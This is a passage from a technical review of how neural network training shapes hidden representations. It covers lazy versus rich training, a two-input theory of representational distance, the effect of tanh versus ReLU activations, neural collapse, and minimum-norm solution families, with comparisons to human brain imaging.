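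A lazily trained layer keeps roughly the representation its random weights gave it. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022) explain in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* that randomly projecting inputs into more dimensions does not distort their similarity structure. The layer's similarity matrix therefore stays close to that of the raw inputs, as the input-similarity account predicts. Small initial weights favour rich training, in which the hidden units come to reflect the structure of the task.

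Chizat and colleagues found that making standard convolutional image networks lazier reduced their accuracy, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks. More recent studies have also found disadvantages to lazy training on small tasks. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), only networks with small initial weights gave correct answers for inputs not seen in training. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies networks that judge whether two symbols are the same. Rich networks reached the best possible accuracy once they had trained on enough different symbols. Lazy networks can also learn the task, but the number of symbols they need may grow with the square of the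 input's dimension.

### A theory of two inputs

Van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, worked out how far apart training should leave the representations of two inputs. They wanted the theory to hold for many architectures, so they assumed almost nothing about the network except that it is smooth, meaning that nearby points stay near each other as they pass through it.

They split the network at a hidden layer. The encoder maps each input to its representation, and the decoder maps the representation to an output. If two representations are close enough, both maps are approximately linear in the region between them:

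$$h(x_2)-h(x_1)\approx D_h(x_2-x_1),\qquad \hat y_2-\hat y_1\approx D_yD_h(x_2-x_1),$$

where $h(x)$ is the representation of $x$, $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are the predicted outputs, and $D_h$ and $D_y$ are matrices of slopes. The main assumption is that gradient descent acts on these slopes directly, at effective learning rates $1/\tau_h$ for the encoder and $1/\tau_y$ for the decoder. In a real network, gradient descent changes the weights, and the slopes change as a result. Van Rossem and Saxe expect the assumption to hold when a network is so large and flexible that its architecture hardly restricts how the slopes can change. They also consider only cases in which the two representations move straight towards or away from each other.

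Write $X$ for the distance between the inputs, $Y$ for the distance between their target outputs, $r$ for the distance between their representations and $p$ for the distance between their predicted outputs. The theory then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}r^2=-\frac{X^2}{\tau_h}\,w,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{p^2}{r^2}\right)=-\frac{1}{\tau_y}\,w,\qquad w=p^2-(\hat y_2-\hat y_1)\cdot(y_2-y_1).$$

If the predicted difference points in the right direction, $w$ equals $p(p-Y)$. This is negative when the predictions are too close together, which moves the representations apart, and positive when the predictions are too far apart, which moves the representations together. When the predictions are correct, $w$ is zero and the representations stop moving.

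Both rates of change are proportional to $w$, so a suitable combination of the two quantities stays constant throughout training:

$$A_{\text{high}}=r^2-\frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}X^2\,\frac{p^2}{r^2}.$$

The values of $r$ and $p$ at the start of training fix $A_{\text{high}}$, which therefore depends on the inputs and the initial weights but not on the labels. At the end, $p=Y$. Substituting this gives a quadratic equation for the final squared distance, with the solution

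$$r^2_{\text{final}}=\frac{A_{\text{high}}}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{high}}^2}{4}+A_{\text{low}}^2},\qquad A_{\text{low}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}}\;X\,Y.$$

The labels enter only through $A_{\text{low}}$. Small initial weights make both parts of $A_{\text{high}}$ small, so the final squared distance is close to $A_{\text{low}}$. If $A_{\text{high}}$ is large and positive, the final squared distance is close to $A_{\text{high}}$ instead. With equal learning rates for the encoder and decoder, the formula gives:

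| $A_{\text{high}}$ | Input distance | Output distance | $A_{\text{low}}$ | Final squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the last two rows, the network has to produce different outputs for one pair and the same output for the other, yet the final distances are almost the same. The labels barely affect these distances because the decoder can fit two distant representations separately, without either having to move. When the representations start close together, the decoder cannot change its output for one without changing it for the other. Suppose two inputs share a target output and the network already gets one of them right. It can correct the other by changing the decoder or by moving the second representation towards the first. Gradient descent does some of both, so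 the representations of inputs with the same target end up together.

The first three rows partly support the objective-based account. Two inputs with the same target merge however far apart they began, as the account predicts for distinctions that are irrelevant to the task. But $A_{\text{low}}$ is the product of the input distance and the output distance, so among pairs that the task separates, those that were further apart as inputs end up further apart in the representation. Input similarity therefore still influences how prominent a distinction becomes, even when the objective determines whether it remains at all.

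### Tests on networks

Van Rossem and Saxe first trained networks on only two inputs. Once they had fitted the two learning rates, the theory closely matched the changing distances in a network with 20 layers of 500 units. It also matched them in convolutional, shallow and narrow networks, and with several activation functions. To check whether any similar equations with two adjustable constants would fit as well, they tried four altered versions. The error of the fit rose from 0.92 to between 2.99 and 16.61.

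They then tested tasks with more inputs, beginning with exclusive or (XOR). The inputs are the four corners of a square, and the target is 1 if exactly one coordinate is 1, and 0 otherwise. Corners with the same target are diagonally opposite, so the pairs that should merge are the farthest apart. In the 20-layer network, both pairs merged when the initial weights were small, and neither did when they were large. In a two-layer network with small initial weights, only one pair merged. A network this shallow lacks the flexibility the theory assumes, so its architecture also affects which inputs merge.

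The second task was a version of one in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022). Each input was a 5-by-5-pixel image of a blurred blob at one of 900 positions, with an extra signal that indicated which of two contexts applied. The network had to report the blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. With large initial weights, a five-layer network kept a two-dimensional square of positions for each context. With small initial weights, each square collapsed along the direction that didn't matter in that context, leaving two lines.

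The formula predicts a single line, because every image in one context has a partner in the other with the same target. Van Rossem and Saxe explain that inputs from different contexts start much further apart and so take longer to merge. When they reduced the initial weights again, the two lines became one. So at moderately small initial weights, the distinction between contexts survived because it was large in the input, although the network did not need it to produce the target outputs.

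For a more realistic test, van Rossem and Saxe used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a small network 50 times from small initial weights, averaged the distances between the representations of 100 images, and compared these with the theory's predictions. The correlation was 0.703. Much of this comes from images of the same digit ending up close together. Without those same-digit pairs the correlation was 0.512, so the theory accounts for about a quarter of the variation among the remaining pairs. In the usual coding of the targets, any two different digits are equally far apart. If van Rossem and Saxe used that coding, the 0.512 mostly reflects input distance, since output distance could not have produced it.

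Van Rossem and Saxe had to adjust the predictions to get these figures, because the formula treats each pair in isolation. In the four-input example, $x_1$ and $x_3$ should merge at small weights, but the formula puts $x_2$ at a squared distance of 4 from $x_1$ and about 8.9 from $x_3$, which is impossible if $x_1$ and $x_3$ are in the same place. For MNIST, they adjusted each predicted distance using the distances predicted for nearby images, a method they call somewhat arbitrary. They see no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets.

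The theory is also accurate only in the later layers, because it applies only when the representations start close together, and with small initial weights each layer brings them closer by some factor. In the 20-layer network, the fit was good only in the second half. With very large initial weights, the representations start too far apart in every layer for the linear approximation to hold. With Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, the theory did not describe the course of training well, but its predictions for the final arrangement still held.

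### The same comparison in human brains

Flesch and colleagues devised the blob task to find out whether the brain's representations resemble those of lazy or rich networks. They used networks with one hidden layer of 100 units and trained 30 at each of a range of initial weight sizes. At the lazy end of the range, the hidden layer reproduced the grid of blob positions in both contexts. At the rich end, it compressed the irrelevant direction in each context and placed the two relevant directions at right angles.

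The lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but the rich networks were more robust to noisy inputs. The rich networks also needed fewer dimensions. Six principal components captured 95% of their variance, compared with nine for the lazy networks. The rich networks kept full accuracy with three of those six components, while the lazy networks needed eight.

The human version used pictures of trees that varied in how many leaves and branches they had. Participants learned by trial and error which trees would grow in each of two gardens. In one garden only the leaves mattered, and in the other only the branches. After training, 31 people did the task in a brain scanner, and Flesch and colleagues compared the similarities between their activity patterns for different trees with those predicted by the grid and the right-angled arrangement.

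In early visual cortex, activity mainly followed the density of branches, whichever garden the participant was in. The right-angled arrangement best fitted activity in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex and in the mid-cingulate cortex. Flesch and colleagues could decode a feature that was irrelevant in the current garden from early visual cortex, but not reliably from the other three regions. Participants whose activity in those three regions fitted the right-angled arrangement better also kept the two rules more separate in their choices (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.38).

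In the same brain, one region mostly preserved differences in the input, while others mostly kept what the task required. Flesch and colleagues found a similar progression in a convolutional network trained on the tree pictures from small initial weights. Its early layer represented the pictures as a grid, and an intermediate layer represented them in the right-angled arrangement. With large initial weights, every layer kept the irrelevant feature.

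The match with rich networks doesn't show how the brain came to have these representations. The experiment didn't control the initial strength of the participants' synapses, and Flesch and colleagues say that they varied the networks' initial weights to generate different geometries, not to model the brain's wiring. A network that began with large weights also reached the rich arrangement when they added a penalty on large weights during training. The match is also imperfect. Rich networks had lower-dimensional representations than lazy ones, but explaining 95% of the variance took 15 to 19 components in the frontal and parietal regions and only 9 in early visual cortex. Flesch and colleagues reply that two components were enough to detect the right-angled arrangement.

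They also reanalysed recordings from single neurons in two macaques that had done a similar task with colour and motion. One animal's neurons showed the right-angled arrangement, while the other's responded mostly to a single feature in both contexts. (In a later correction, Flesch and colleagues said that they had swapped the labels for colour and motion in the figures.)

Other recordings from animals give mixed evidence. The review by Flesch and colleagues describes a memory task in which the neurons' activity had close to the largest possible number of dimensions, as expected after lazy learning. In another study, in which monkeys sorted the same pictures by two different schemes, 29% of the prefrontal neurons were active during only one scheme and 2% during both, which fits rich learning better. The review also describes a study that compared recurrent networks, which feed their activity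 back into themselves, on different cognitive tasks. Only tasks in which the right response to an input could change led to task-specific representations. The task's demands, alongside the initial weights, may therefore influence how much a representation changes.

### Beyond a single scale from lazy to rich

In the two-point theory, $A_{\text{high}}$ is the difference between one quantity set by the encoder and another set by the decoder. Large initial weights therefore preserve the input's geometry only if the encoder's quantity is larger. Suppose that the learning rates are equal, $X=1$, and both $r^2$ and $p^2/r^2$ start at 10. Then $A_{\text{high}}=0$, and the labels determine the final distance as fully as they do at small weights. If the decoder's quantity starts larger, $A_{\text{high}}$ is negative. At $A_{\text{high}}=-10$, the final squared distance is about 0.39 when $A_{\text{low}}=2$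 and zero when the targets are equal.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, studied this balance in networks with two linear layers, where they could solve the equations of training exactly. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices of the first and second layers, they assume that

$$W_2^{\top}W_2-W_1W_1^{\top}=\lambda I$$

at the start, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The number $\lambda$ then stays the same throughout training, much as $A_{\text{high}}$ does. Dominé and colleagues found that whether a network learns lazily or richly depends on its architecture and on the relative size of its layers' weights as well as their overall size. Even small initial weights can produce lazy training if the layers are unequal. Conversely, the position paper *Position* (2025) reports that when $\lambda=0$, task-specific representations can emerge at any overall scale.

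Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue that the word "rich" covers several different kinds of change. They treat the representations of all inputs in a class as a cloud of points and measure how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds. Their measure, manifold capacity, is high when the clouds remain separable even after a random projection into few dimensions. It depends approximately on the clouds' radius $R$, relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and on their dimension $D$:

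$$\text{capacity}\approx\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D}.$$

A network can therefore make its classes easier to separate by reducing the radius $R$ of each class's cloud of points or its dimension $D$. In two-layer networks, moderately rich training reduced both. Still richer training lowered the dimension further but let the radius grow again. Such a change can still raise the capacity, for example from 0.20 at $R=1$ and $D=10$ to 0.25 at $R=2$ and $D=5$. Two networks can both learn richly and separate their classes equally well, yet arrange the inputs within each class quite differently.

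Chou and colleagues also distinguish how much training changes a network from how useful its features were at the start. They trained recurrent networks on simple decision tasks and varied the rank of the initial connection matrix, which limits how many independent directions the connections can use. Low-rank networks started with a lower capacity and changed more during training, but they ended with about the same capacity as the high-rank networks. Measuring only the change would therefore suggest that the low-rank networks had more task-relevant features than they did.

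Chou and colleagues also found a weakness in target alignment, the alignment between representations and labels. In one experiment with two-layer networks, they varied the dimension of the input clouds so that some networks started with more useful features than others. Target alignment ranked these starting points in the wrong order, while capacity ranked them correctly.

Too much feature learning can make a network's features less useful for new tasks. Chou and colleagues trained image networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, at different points between lazy and rich. They then trained a linear probe on each network's last layer to recognise the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, a related collection. As training became richer, accuracy on the original classes kept improving, but accuracy on the new classes improved at first and then fell sharply in the richest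 networks. This would be expected if very rich training suppresses distinctions that don't help predict the original labels, because some of those distinctions help to tell the new classes apart.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about networks trained on one task and then another. It finds that, for some combinations of tasks, an intermediate regime generalises better than either extreme.

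## How activation function, noise and depth shift the balance

Small initial weights let a network reshape its representations, but how closely those representations resemble the labels also depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, while tanh maps every sum into the range from −1 to 1. Alleman and colleagues found that representations in tanh networks came to resemble the labels, while those in ReLU networks kept more of the structure of the inputs.

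### Four clusters, two labels

Their basic task has four randomly placed cluster centres, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and each training input is one of the centres plus random noise. $x_1$ and $x_2$ share one label, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ share the other. The centres are all about equally far apart, so the raw inputs don't group by label. If the distances were exactly equal, the inputs' target alignment would be $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58.

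Alleman and colleagues trained 20 networks with one hidden layer in each condition. The tanh and ReLU networks both learned the task, but the tanh networks ended with higher target alignment and the ReLU networks with higher input alignment. They also tried to decode groupings that the task didn't require, such as $x_1$ and $x_3$ against $x_2$ and $x_4$. Decoding worked well in both kinds of network, but it became easier during training in the ReLU networks and harder in the tanh networks.

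The reason lies in how gradient descent changes the weights $w$ leading into a hidden unit:

$$\Delta w=\sum_i \epsilon_i\,f'(w\cdot x_i)\,x_i.$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the output error on input $i$ times the unit's output weight, and $f'$ is the slope of the activation function. Each input moves $w$ towards or away from itself by an amount proportional to the slope. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 as the sum gets further from zero, which is called saturation.

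Take a unit that raises the output for the class of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and suppose that the errors on all four inputs are the same size:

| Input | $\epsilon_i$ | $w\cdot x_i$ | ReLU: $\epsilon_i f'$ | Tanh: $\epsilon_i f'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | +1 | 2 | +1 | +0.07 |
| $x_2$ | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.79 |
| $x_3$ | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.79 |
| $x_4$ | −1 | −2 | 0 | −0.07 |

If the centres are nearly at right angles, adding a multiple of one to $w$ hardly affects the unit's response to the others. The ReLU unit therefore responds more and more to $x_1$ and never learns from $x_2$, because $x_2$ doesn't activate it. Its response to $x_3$ falls to zero and stays there, so it ends up detecting only one cluster. The tanh unit already responds strongly to $x_1$ and learns mostly from $x_2$ and $x_3$. Its output ends up matching the label, positive for both members of one class and negative for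 both members of the other.

Some ReLU units do learn the label, because they happen to start out active for both $x_1$ and $x_2$. A ReLU layer therefore contains both these units and specialised ones, which preserve the differences within each class. Alleman and colleagues froze the output weights at 1 or −1 to make this analysis tractable, but the results were essentially the same when they trained those weights too.

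### Harder tasks and noisier inputs

Alleman and colleagues then varied how well a straight boundary could separate the classes, using a parameter $\delta$. At $\delta=1$ the centres are equidistant, as before. At $\delta=0$ they form the XOR square from the previous section, and the two class averages coincide. This leaves no class difference for the weights to align with, and neither tanh nor ReLU networks developed a label-like hidden layer. In tanh networks, the hidden layer discarded most of the input's structure once $\delta$ exceeded a small value. In ReLU networks, it became more label-like gradually as $\delta$ increased and kept clear traces of the input at every value.

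Noise in the training inputs weakened the contrast between tanh and ReLU networks. As noise increased, tanh networks switched abruptly from mirroring the labels to preserving the input, and the switch took more noise when the classes were easier to separate. ReLU networks changed less. Moderate noise made them somewhat more label-like, apparently by preventing some units from specialising in one cluster, but their target alignment fell again at very high noise, which Alleman and colleagues do not explain.

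To test whether the pattern depended on having only four clusters, they generated tasks with 8 or 32 clusters, between one binary label and one fewer than the number of clusters, and a preset alignment between inputs and labels. As this input-label alignment increased, the hidden layer's target alignment always rose more steeply in tanh networks. When there were few labels, the representation encoded each label along much the same direction whatever the values of the others, but it did so less when there were many, because the targets themselves lacked this regularity.

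Image networks behaved the same way, though the size of the effect varied. Alleman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, a standard residual network, on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They merged each dataset's ten classes into five labels of two classes each, so they could measure the geometry of classes within a label as they had with clusters.

### Is saturation the cause?

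Tanh and ReLU also differ near zero, where tanh is almost a straight line and ReLU has a corner. To separate the two explanations, Alleman and colleagues gave ReLU an upper limit:

$$f(z)=\min(\max(z,0),1).$$

Networks using an activation function that keeps ReLU's corner but goes flat on both sides behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU sideways so that it was straight around zero made its representations only modestly more label-like. Saturation on both sides is therefore the main cause of the difference between tanh and ReLU networks in these experiments.

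The activation function's effect varies between tasks. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained recurrent networks to judge either motion or colour, depending on a cue. They used ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid function, which flattens at 0 and 1. By Alleman and colleagues' argument, the sigmoid networks should have resembled the tanh ones, but on this task they were closer to the ReLU networks. The tanh networks suppressed the irrelevant property least.

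The tanh and ReLU networks ignored the irrelevant property in different ways. In simplified circuits that Tolmachev and Engel fitted to the networks, the cue drove the tanh units for the irrelevant property into saturation, where further input couldn't change their activity, but it inhibited those units in ReLU networks. When the researchers made the irrelevant signal stronger than any in training, it biased the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but had no effect on tanh networks. The tanh networks were better protected against using the irrelevant property, even though it was more prominent in them.

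Differences in design could explain the disagreement. Motion and colour each matter under one of the cues, so a network can't permanently discard either, whereas Alleman and colleagues' task never required networks to represent differences within a class. Tolmachev and Engel also penalised high activity during training, which may have favoured switching units off in networks whose units can rest at zero on a flat part of the activation function. They didn't test these explanations, but their result shows that tanh networks don't always represent only what the current task requires.

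### Why later layers resemble the labels more

Alleman and colleagues found that target alignment rose and input alignment fell from one layer to the next in networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers. They used 32 clusters and 5 labels that were not linearly separable in the input. In the easier task, each label depended on combinations of two input dimensions. In the harder task, it depended on all five underlying binary variables, such as whether an even number of them were 1. The final layer's representation resembled the labels more with tanh than with ReLU, especially on the harder task.

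Part of the reason is that in such a network, if a layer gives two inputs the same representation, every later layer does too. The last hidden layer also feeds a linear readout, so it must make the classes linearly separable, which earlier layers don't have to do.

For very wide linear networks in the rich regime, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, derived the similarity matrix of every layer. With $L$ hidden layers and $P$ training inputs, it is

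$$K_\ell=K_0+P^{\,\ell/L-1}\;Y\,U^{-(L-\ell+1)}\,Y^{\top},$$

where $K_0$ is the similarity matrix of the raw inputs, $Y$ contains the labels, and $U$ is a small matrix with one row and column per output. With four layers and 10,000 inputs, the factor in front of the label term is 1/1,000 in the first layer, then 1/100, 1/10 and 1. The input term doesn't shrink at all. In these networks, training adds the structure of the labels to that of the inputs without replacing it.

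The formula also shows that target alignment can overstate how much of the variance the label accounts for. Suppose 500 inputs of equal length, all at right angles to each other, are split into two equal classes labelled 1 and −1. The label then accounts for about half the variance in the last layer, but the target alignment is 0.999. The label contributes to all 250,000 entries of the matrix and the inputs only to the 500 on its diagonal, so the other half of the variance barely affects the alignment.

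How much each layer contributes to separating classes depends on the network's nonlinearity and on randomness in training. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, measured how much each layer reduced the variance within classes relative to the variance between them. They varied the activation function in steps from linear to ReLU. In strongly nonlinear networks with little randomness, the deep layers did most of the separating. Adding noise to the data and labels spread the separation more evenly across layers and eventually shifted it to the early ones. More dropout, higher learning rates and smaller batches had the same effect. Test accuracy on MNIST was highest when all layers contributed about equally.

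Shi and colleagues compare the network to a chain of blocks joined by springs and pulled from the output end. Friction, which stands for nonlinearity, absorbs some of the pull before it reaches the first springs, while shaking, which stands for noise, evens out the stretch. The comparison reproduces the pattern well but doesn't derive it from the behaviour of individual units. It suggests that an early layer may keep the input's structure because later layers absorb most of the objective's influence.

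### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training data, the last layer can lose nearly everything except the label. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, called this neural collapse. They trained 480 networks of three common designs on seven image datasets and described four changes:

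1. The representations of all training images in a class converge on the class average.
2. The class averages become equally long (measured from their common centre) and equally far apart. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees.
3. The readout weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The network's decision becomes a choice of the nearest class average.

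At that limit the target alignment is 1, as in the B-only layer of the four-input example. A cat's representation is then no closer to a dog's than to a truck's, however similar the cat and dog photographs are.

The networks in that study used ReLU, so one-sided saturation doesn't prevent collapse. Mathematical explanations of collapse often assume that training can freely adjust the last layer's representations. Alleman and colleagues object that training adjusts weights, and that the inputs, architecture and activation function limit which representations those weights can produce.

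Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, found the opposite order from theirs. She divided the variance within classes by the variance between them. ReLU networks got below 0.01, while tanh and GELU networks (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU) stalled between 0.03 and 0.08. Networks with SiLU, another smooth relative, didn't cleanly reach even the looser threshold of 0.05. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Rupa used deeper networks, trained them long after they had fit the data, and switched to a squared-error loss partway through. Still, tanh's advantage in matching the labels may disappear with prolonged training. The differences are also small in absolute terms, since a ratio of 0.08 leaves only about 7% of the variance within classes.

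Collapse also depends on the loss and on weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. With the usual cross-entropy loss alone, Rupa's networks classified every training image correctly from epoch 10 (the tenth pass through the data) onward, but their ratio was still above 0.076 after 600 epochs. Too much or too little weight decay prevented collapse. Rupa also cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that the form of weight decay in AdamW, a variant of Adam, prevents convergence to the collapsed state.

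The original definition of neural collapse concerns only training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. A network's features can therefore encode almost nothing but the label for training images and still encode other differences among images it hasn't seen. The paper also describes settings in which networks that collapsed further on their training data did worse on test data or on new tasks. Papyan and colleagues had found that test accuracy usually improved during the final phase of training, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but it fell for two of their three ImageNet networks.

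Individual units can respond very differently in networks whose representations have nearly the same geometry. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's ReLU networks, three units out of 500 each responded to one of three classes, and the rest carried little information about the task. In their sigmoidal networks, large groups of units responded to particular combinations of classes, yet the similarity matrices of the two kinds of network looked alike. Someone inspecting a random sample of units would probably have concluded that the ReLU network had hardly learned the task.

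### Activation functions in current transformers

Transformers rarely use tanh in their feedforward layers. According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), the original transformer used ReLU, early language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, and many modern ones use SwiGLU, which passes one weighted sum through a function like SiLU and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Both GELU and SiLU approach zero as the sum becomes very negative and grow without bound as it becomes very positive (*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, 2026).

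The gradient argument therefore predicts that they should behave like ReLU and preserve more of the input. It predicts the same for SwiGLU, whose units compute $u\,s(v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are weighted sums of the input and $s$ is the SiLU-like function. The update to the weights that produce $u$ is proportional to $s(v)$, so a unit learns most from inputs that make $v$ large and hardly at all from those that make it very negative.

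No 2025 or 2026 study seems to test this prediction by comparing input and target alignment in transformers with saturating and non-saturating activation functions. Rupa tested GELU and SiLU, but not in transformers. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) used small transformers and found that their patterns of specialisation depended on the initial weights, not on whether the gated layers used GELU or SiLU. Both functions are flat on only one side, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of saturation.

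*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) trains two-layer networks to add numbers and keep the remainder after division. Networks with tanh generalised very poorly, while ReLU networks generalised well with suitable weight decay. The paper's explanation is that the solution needs a squared term, which the series expansion of tanh around zero lacks. This term is part of the function's shape near zero, which had only a modest effect in Alleman and colleagues' experiments, so the importance of that shape may depend on the task.

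## Why solving a task does not settle which features form

Networks that start from different weights or use different activation functions can solve the same task with different features. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much a network's features can vary while it still solves the task, regardless of how it was trained. Their result is exact for networks with two linear layers, where an input $x$ has the representation $W_1x$ and the output $W_2W_1x$.

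Take any invertible matrix $Q$ and replace $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$. The output becomes

$$W_2Q^{-1}QW_1x=W_2W_1x,$$

so it stays the same for every possible input, while the representation changes from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$.

In the four-input example, the copying layer has A at ±2 and B at ±1, with readout weights of 0 for A and 1 for B. Applying $Q=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ to the layer moves A to ±20 and B to ±0.1. With a readout weight of 10 for B, the network still outputs B, but A's share of the variance rises from 80% to 99.998% and the target alignment drops from 0.24 to almost zero. With $Q=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$ and the readout adjusted to match, the output is again the same, but B accounts for 99.96% of the variance and the target alignment is almost 1.

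### Four families of perfect solutions

Braun and colleagues describe four overlapping families of weights that achieve the lowest possible training error. In the table, $X$ is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, and the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Family | What it minimises besides the error | Similarity matrix of the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost any |
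| Least-squares | Size of the overall map $W_2W_1$ | Almost any |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the activity $W_1X$ plus size of $W_2$ | Fixed by the data |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of $W_1$ plus size of $W_2$ | Fixed by the data |

Least-squares solutions don't respond to input directions that never occur in training, while general solutions may respond to them in any way. Both families allow the same representations of the training inputs. In both, $Q$ can vary freely, and the hidden layer can also represent task-irrelevant properties, provided the readout gives them zero weight or cancels them out.

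Braun and colleagues illustrated this freedom with a task involving 16 items arranged in a hierarchy. Each item was a random vector, and the network had to report which of 31 categories it belonged to (a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not a bird). They found a perfect solution in which the table of hidden activities, with a row for each of 16 hidden units and a column for each item, formed a picture of an elephant. The similarities between the items' hidden activities did not reflect the hierarchy.

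Such pictures are impossible in the two minimum-norm families. Within each family, representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so individual units may still look arbitrary, but the similarity matrix is always the same. In the minimum-representation-norm solution to the hierarchy task, items are more similar the closer they are in the hierarchy. When a network with this type of solution fits its targets exactly, its similarity matrix is the matrix square root of the targets' similarity matrix and does not depend on the geometry of the inputs.

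The minimum-weight-norm solution has the similarity matrix

$$K=X^{\top}VSV^{\top}X,$$

where $\top$ marks the transpose. $V$ and $S$ come from the smallest linear map that solves the task. The columns of $V$ are the input directions to which that map responds, and the diagonal entries of $S$ are the strengths of its responses. The task therefore selects and weights the directions, but the inputs appear on both sides of the product, so a direction along which they vary more also gets more variance in the hidden layer.

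If the four-input network has to report only B, both minimum-norm solutions have the geometry of the B-only layer. The inputs affect the minimum-weight-norm solution if the network must instead report A and B equally, each as 1 or −1. The network must then halve A and keep B the same size, so the strengths are 1/2 and 1. In the hidden layer, A's variance is $4\times\tfrac12=2$ and B's is $1\times1=1$. A therefore accounts for 67% of the variance, compared with 80% in the inputs and 50% in the targets. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, each attribute accounts for 50%.

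For independent attributes like these, an attribute's variance in the hidden layer is its standard deviation in the input times its standard deviation in the target. For training from small initial weights, Van Rossem and Saxe's theory of two inputs gives a matching product of the distance between the inputs and the distance between their outputs.

Braun and colleagues call the geometry of both minimum-norm families "task-specific" because the training data determine it. But the training data include the inputs, so the geometry of a representation that is task-specific in this sense can still depend partly on input similarity.

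### Which kinds of noise favour task-specific representations

In these linear networks, error on new inputs depends only on the overall map $W_2W_1$, which $Q$ leaves unchanged. A network can therefore generalise as well as possible with an arbitrary representation, so if some practical advantage favours task-specific representations, it can't be better generalisation.

Requiring robustness to input noise doesn't settle which features form either. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ to the expected loss, which again depends only on the overall map. This favours least-squares solutions, which allow almost any geometry in the hidden layer.

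Noise in the weights is different. An error in a readout weight does damage in proportion to the activity that the weight receives, and an error in an input weight does damage in proportion to the readout weights that follow it. With the noise levels scaled to keep the formula simple, Braun and colleagues found that the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2+c\right),$$

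where $P$ is the number of training inputs and $c$ is the same for every solution. Only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise it. For the four-input task of reporting B, the two terms are:

| Layer | Squared activity | Squared readout weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Copying, after $Q=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ | 1,600 | 100 | 1,700 |
| B-only, at ±1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
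| B-only, at ±0.71 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the copying layer, A accounts for 16 of the 21, although the correct output doesn't depend on it. The readout weight for A should be zero, so small errors in that weight make the output depend on A. Robustness to weight noise therefore favors discarding task-irrelevant features, while task error alone does not.

When the inputs are whitened, meaning that they vary equally in all directions, the minimum-weight-norm and minimum-representation-norm solutions are the same, so both are robust to weight noise. The two solutions generally differ for other inputs.

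### Checks in nonlinear networks

In a network with ReLU units, $Q$ can't be just any invertible matrix, because mixing the units changes what ReLU does to them. But multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the rescaling by 10 and 0.1 still works.

Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, starting from small weights. They then altered its weights until the hidden units' activities on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. The outputs were not necessarily identical, since the network's confidence could change.

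They also changed networks in ways that preserve the output exactly, by rescaling units, duplicating units while halving their outgoing weights, and adding units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The added units can make many properties the network doesn't use decodable, and even prominent, without affecting any answers. In another set of networks, they changed the input weights only along directions that don't occur in the training images.

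Across eight random starting points, the results agreed with the linear theory. With almost no noise, none of the changes noticeably raised the test error. Weight noise harmed networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units more than the original networks, though it harmed those with duplicated units less than those with rescaled or added units because the noise partly averaged out. Input noise harmed only the networks with changes in the unused input directions.

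### What regularisation and the optimiser contribute

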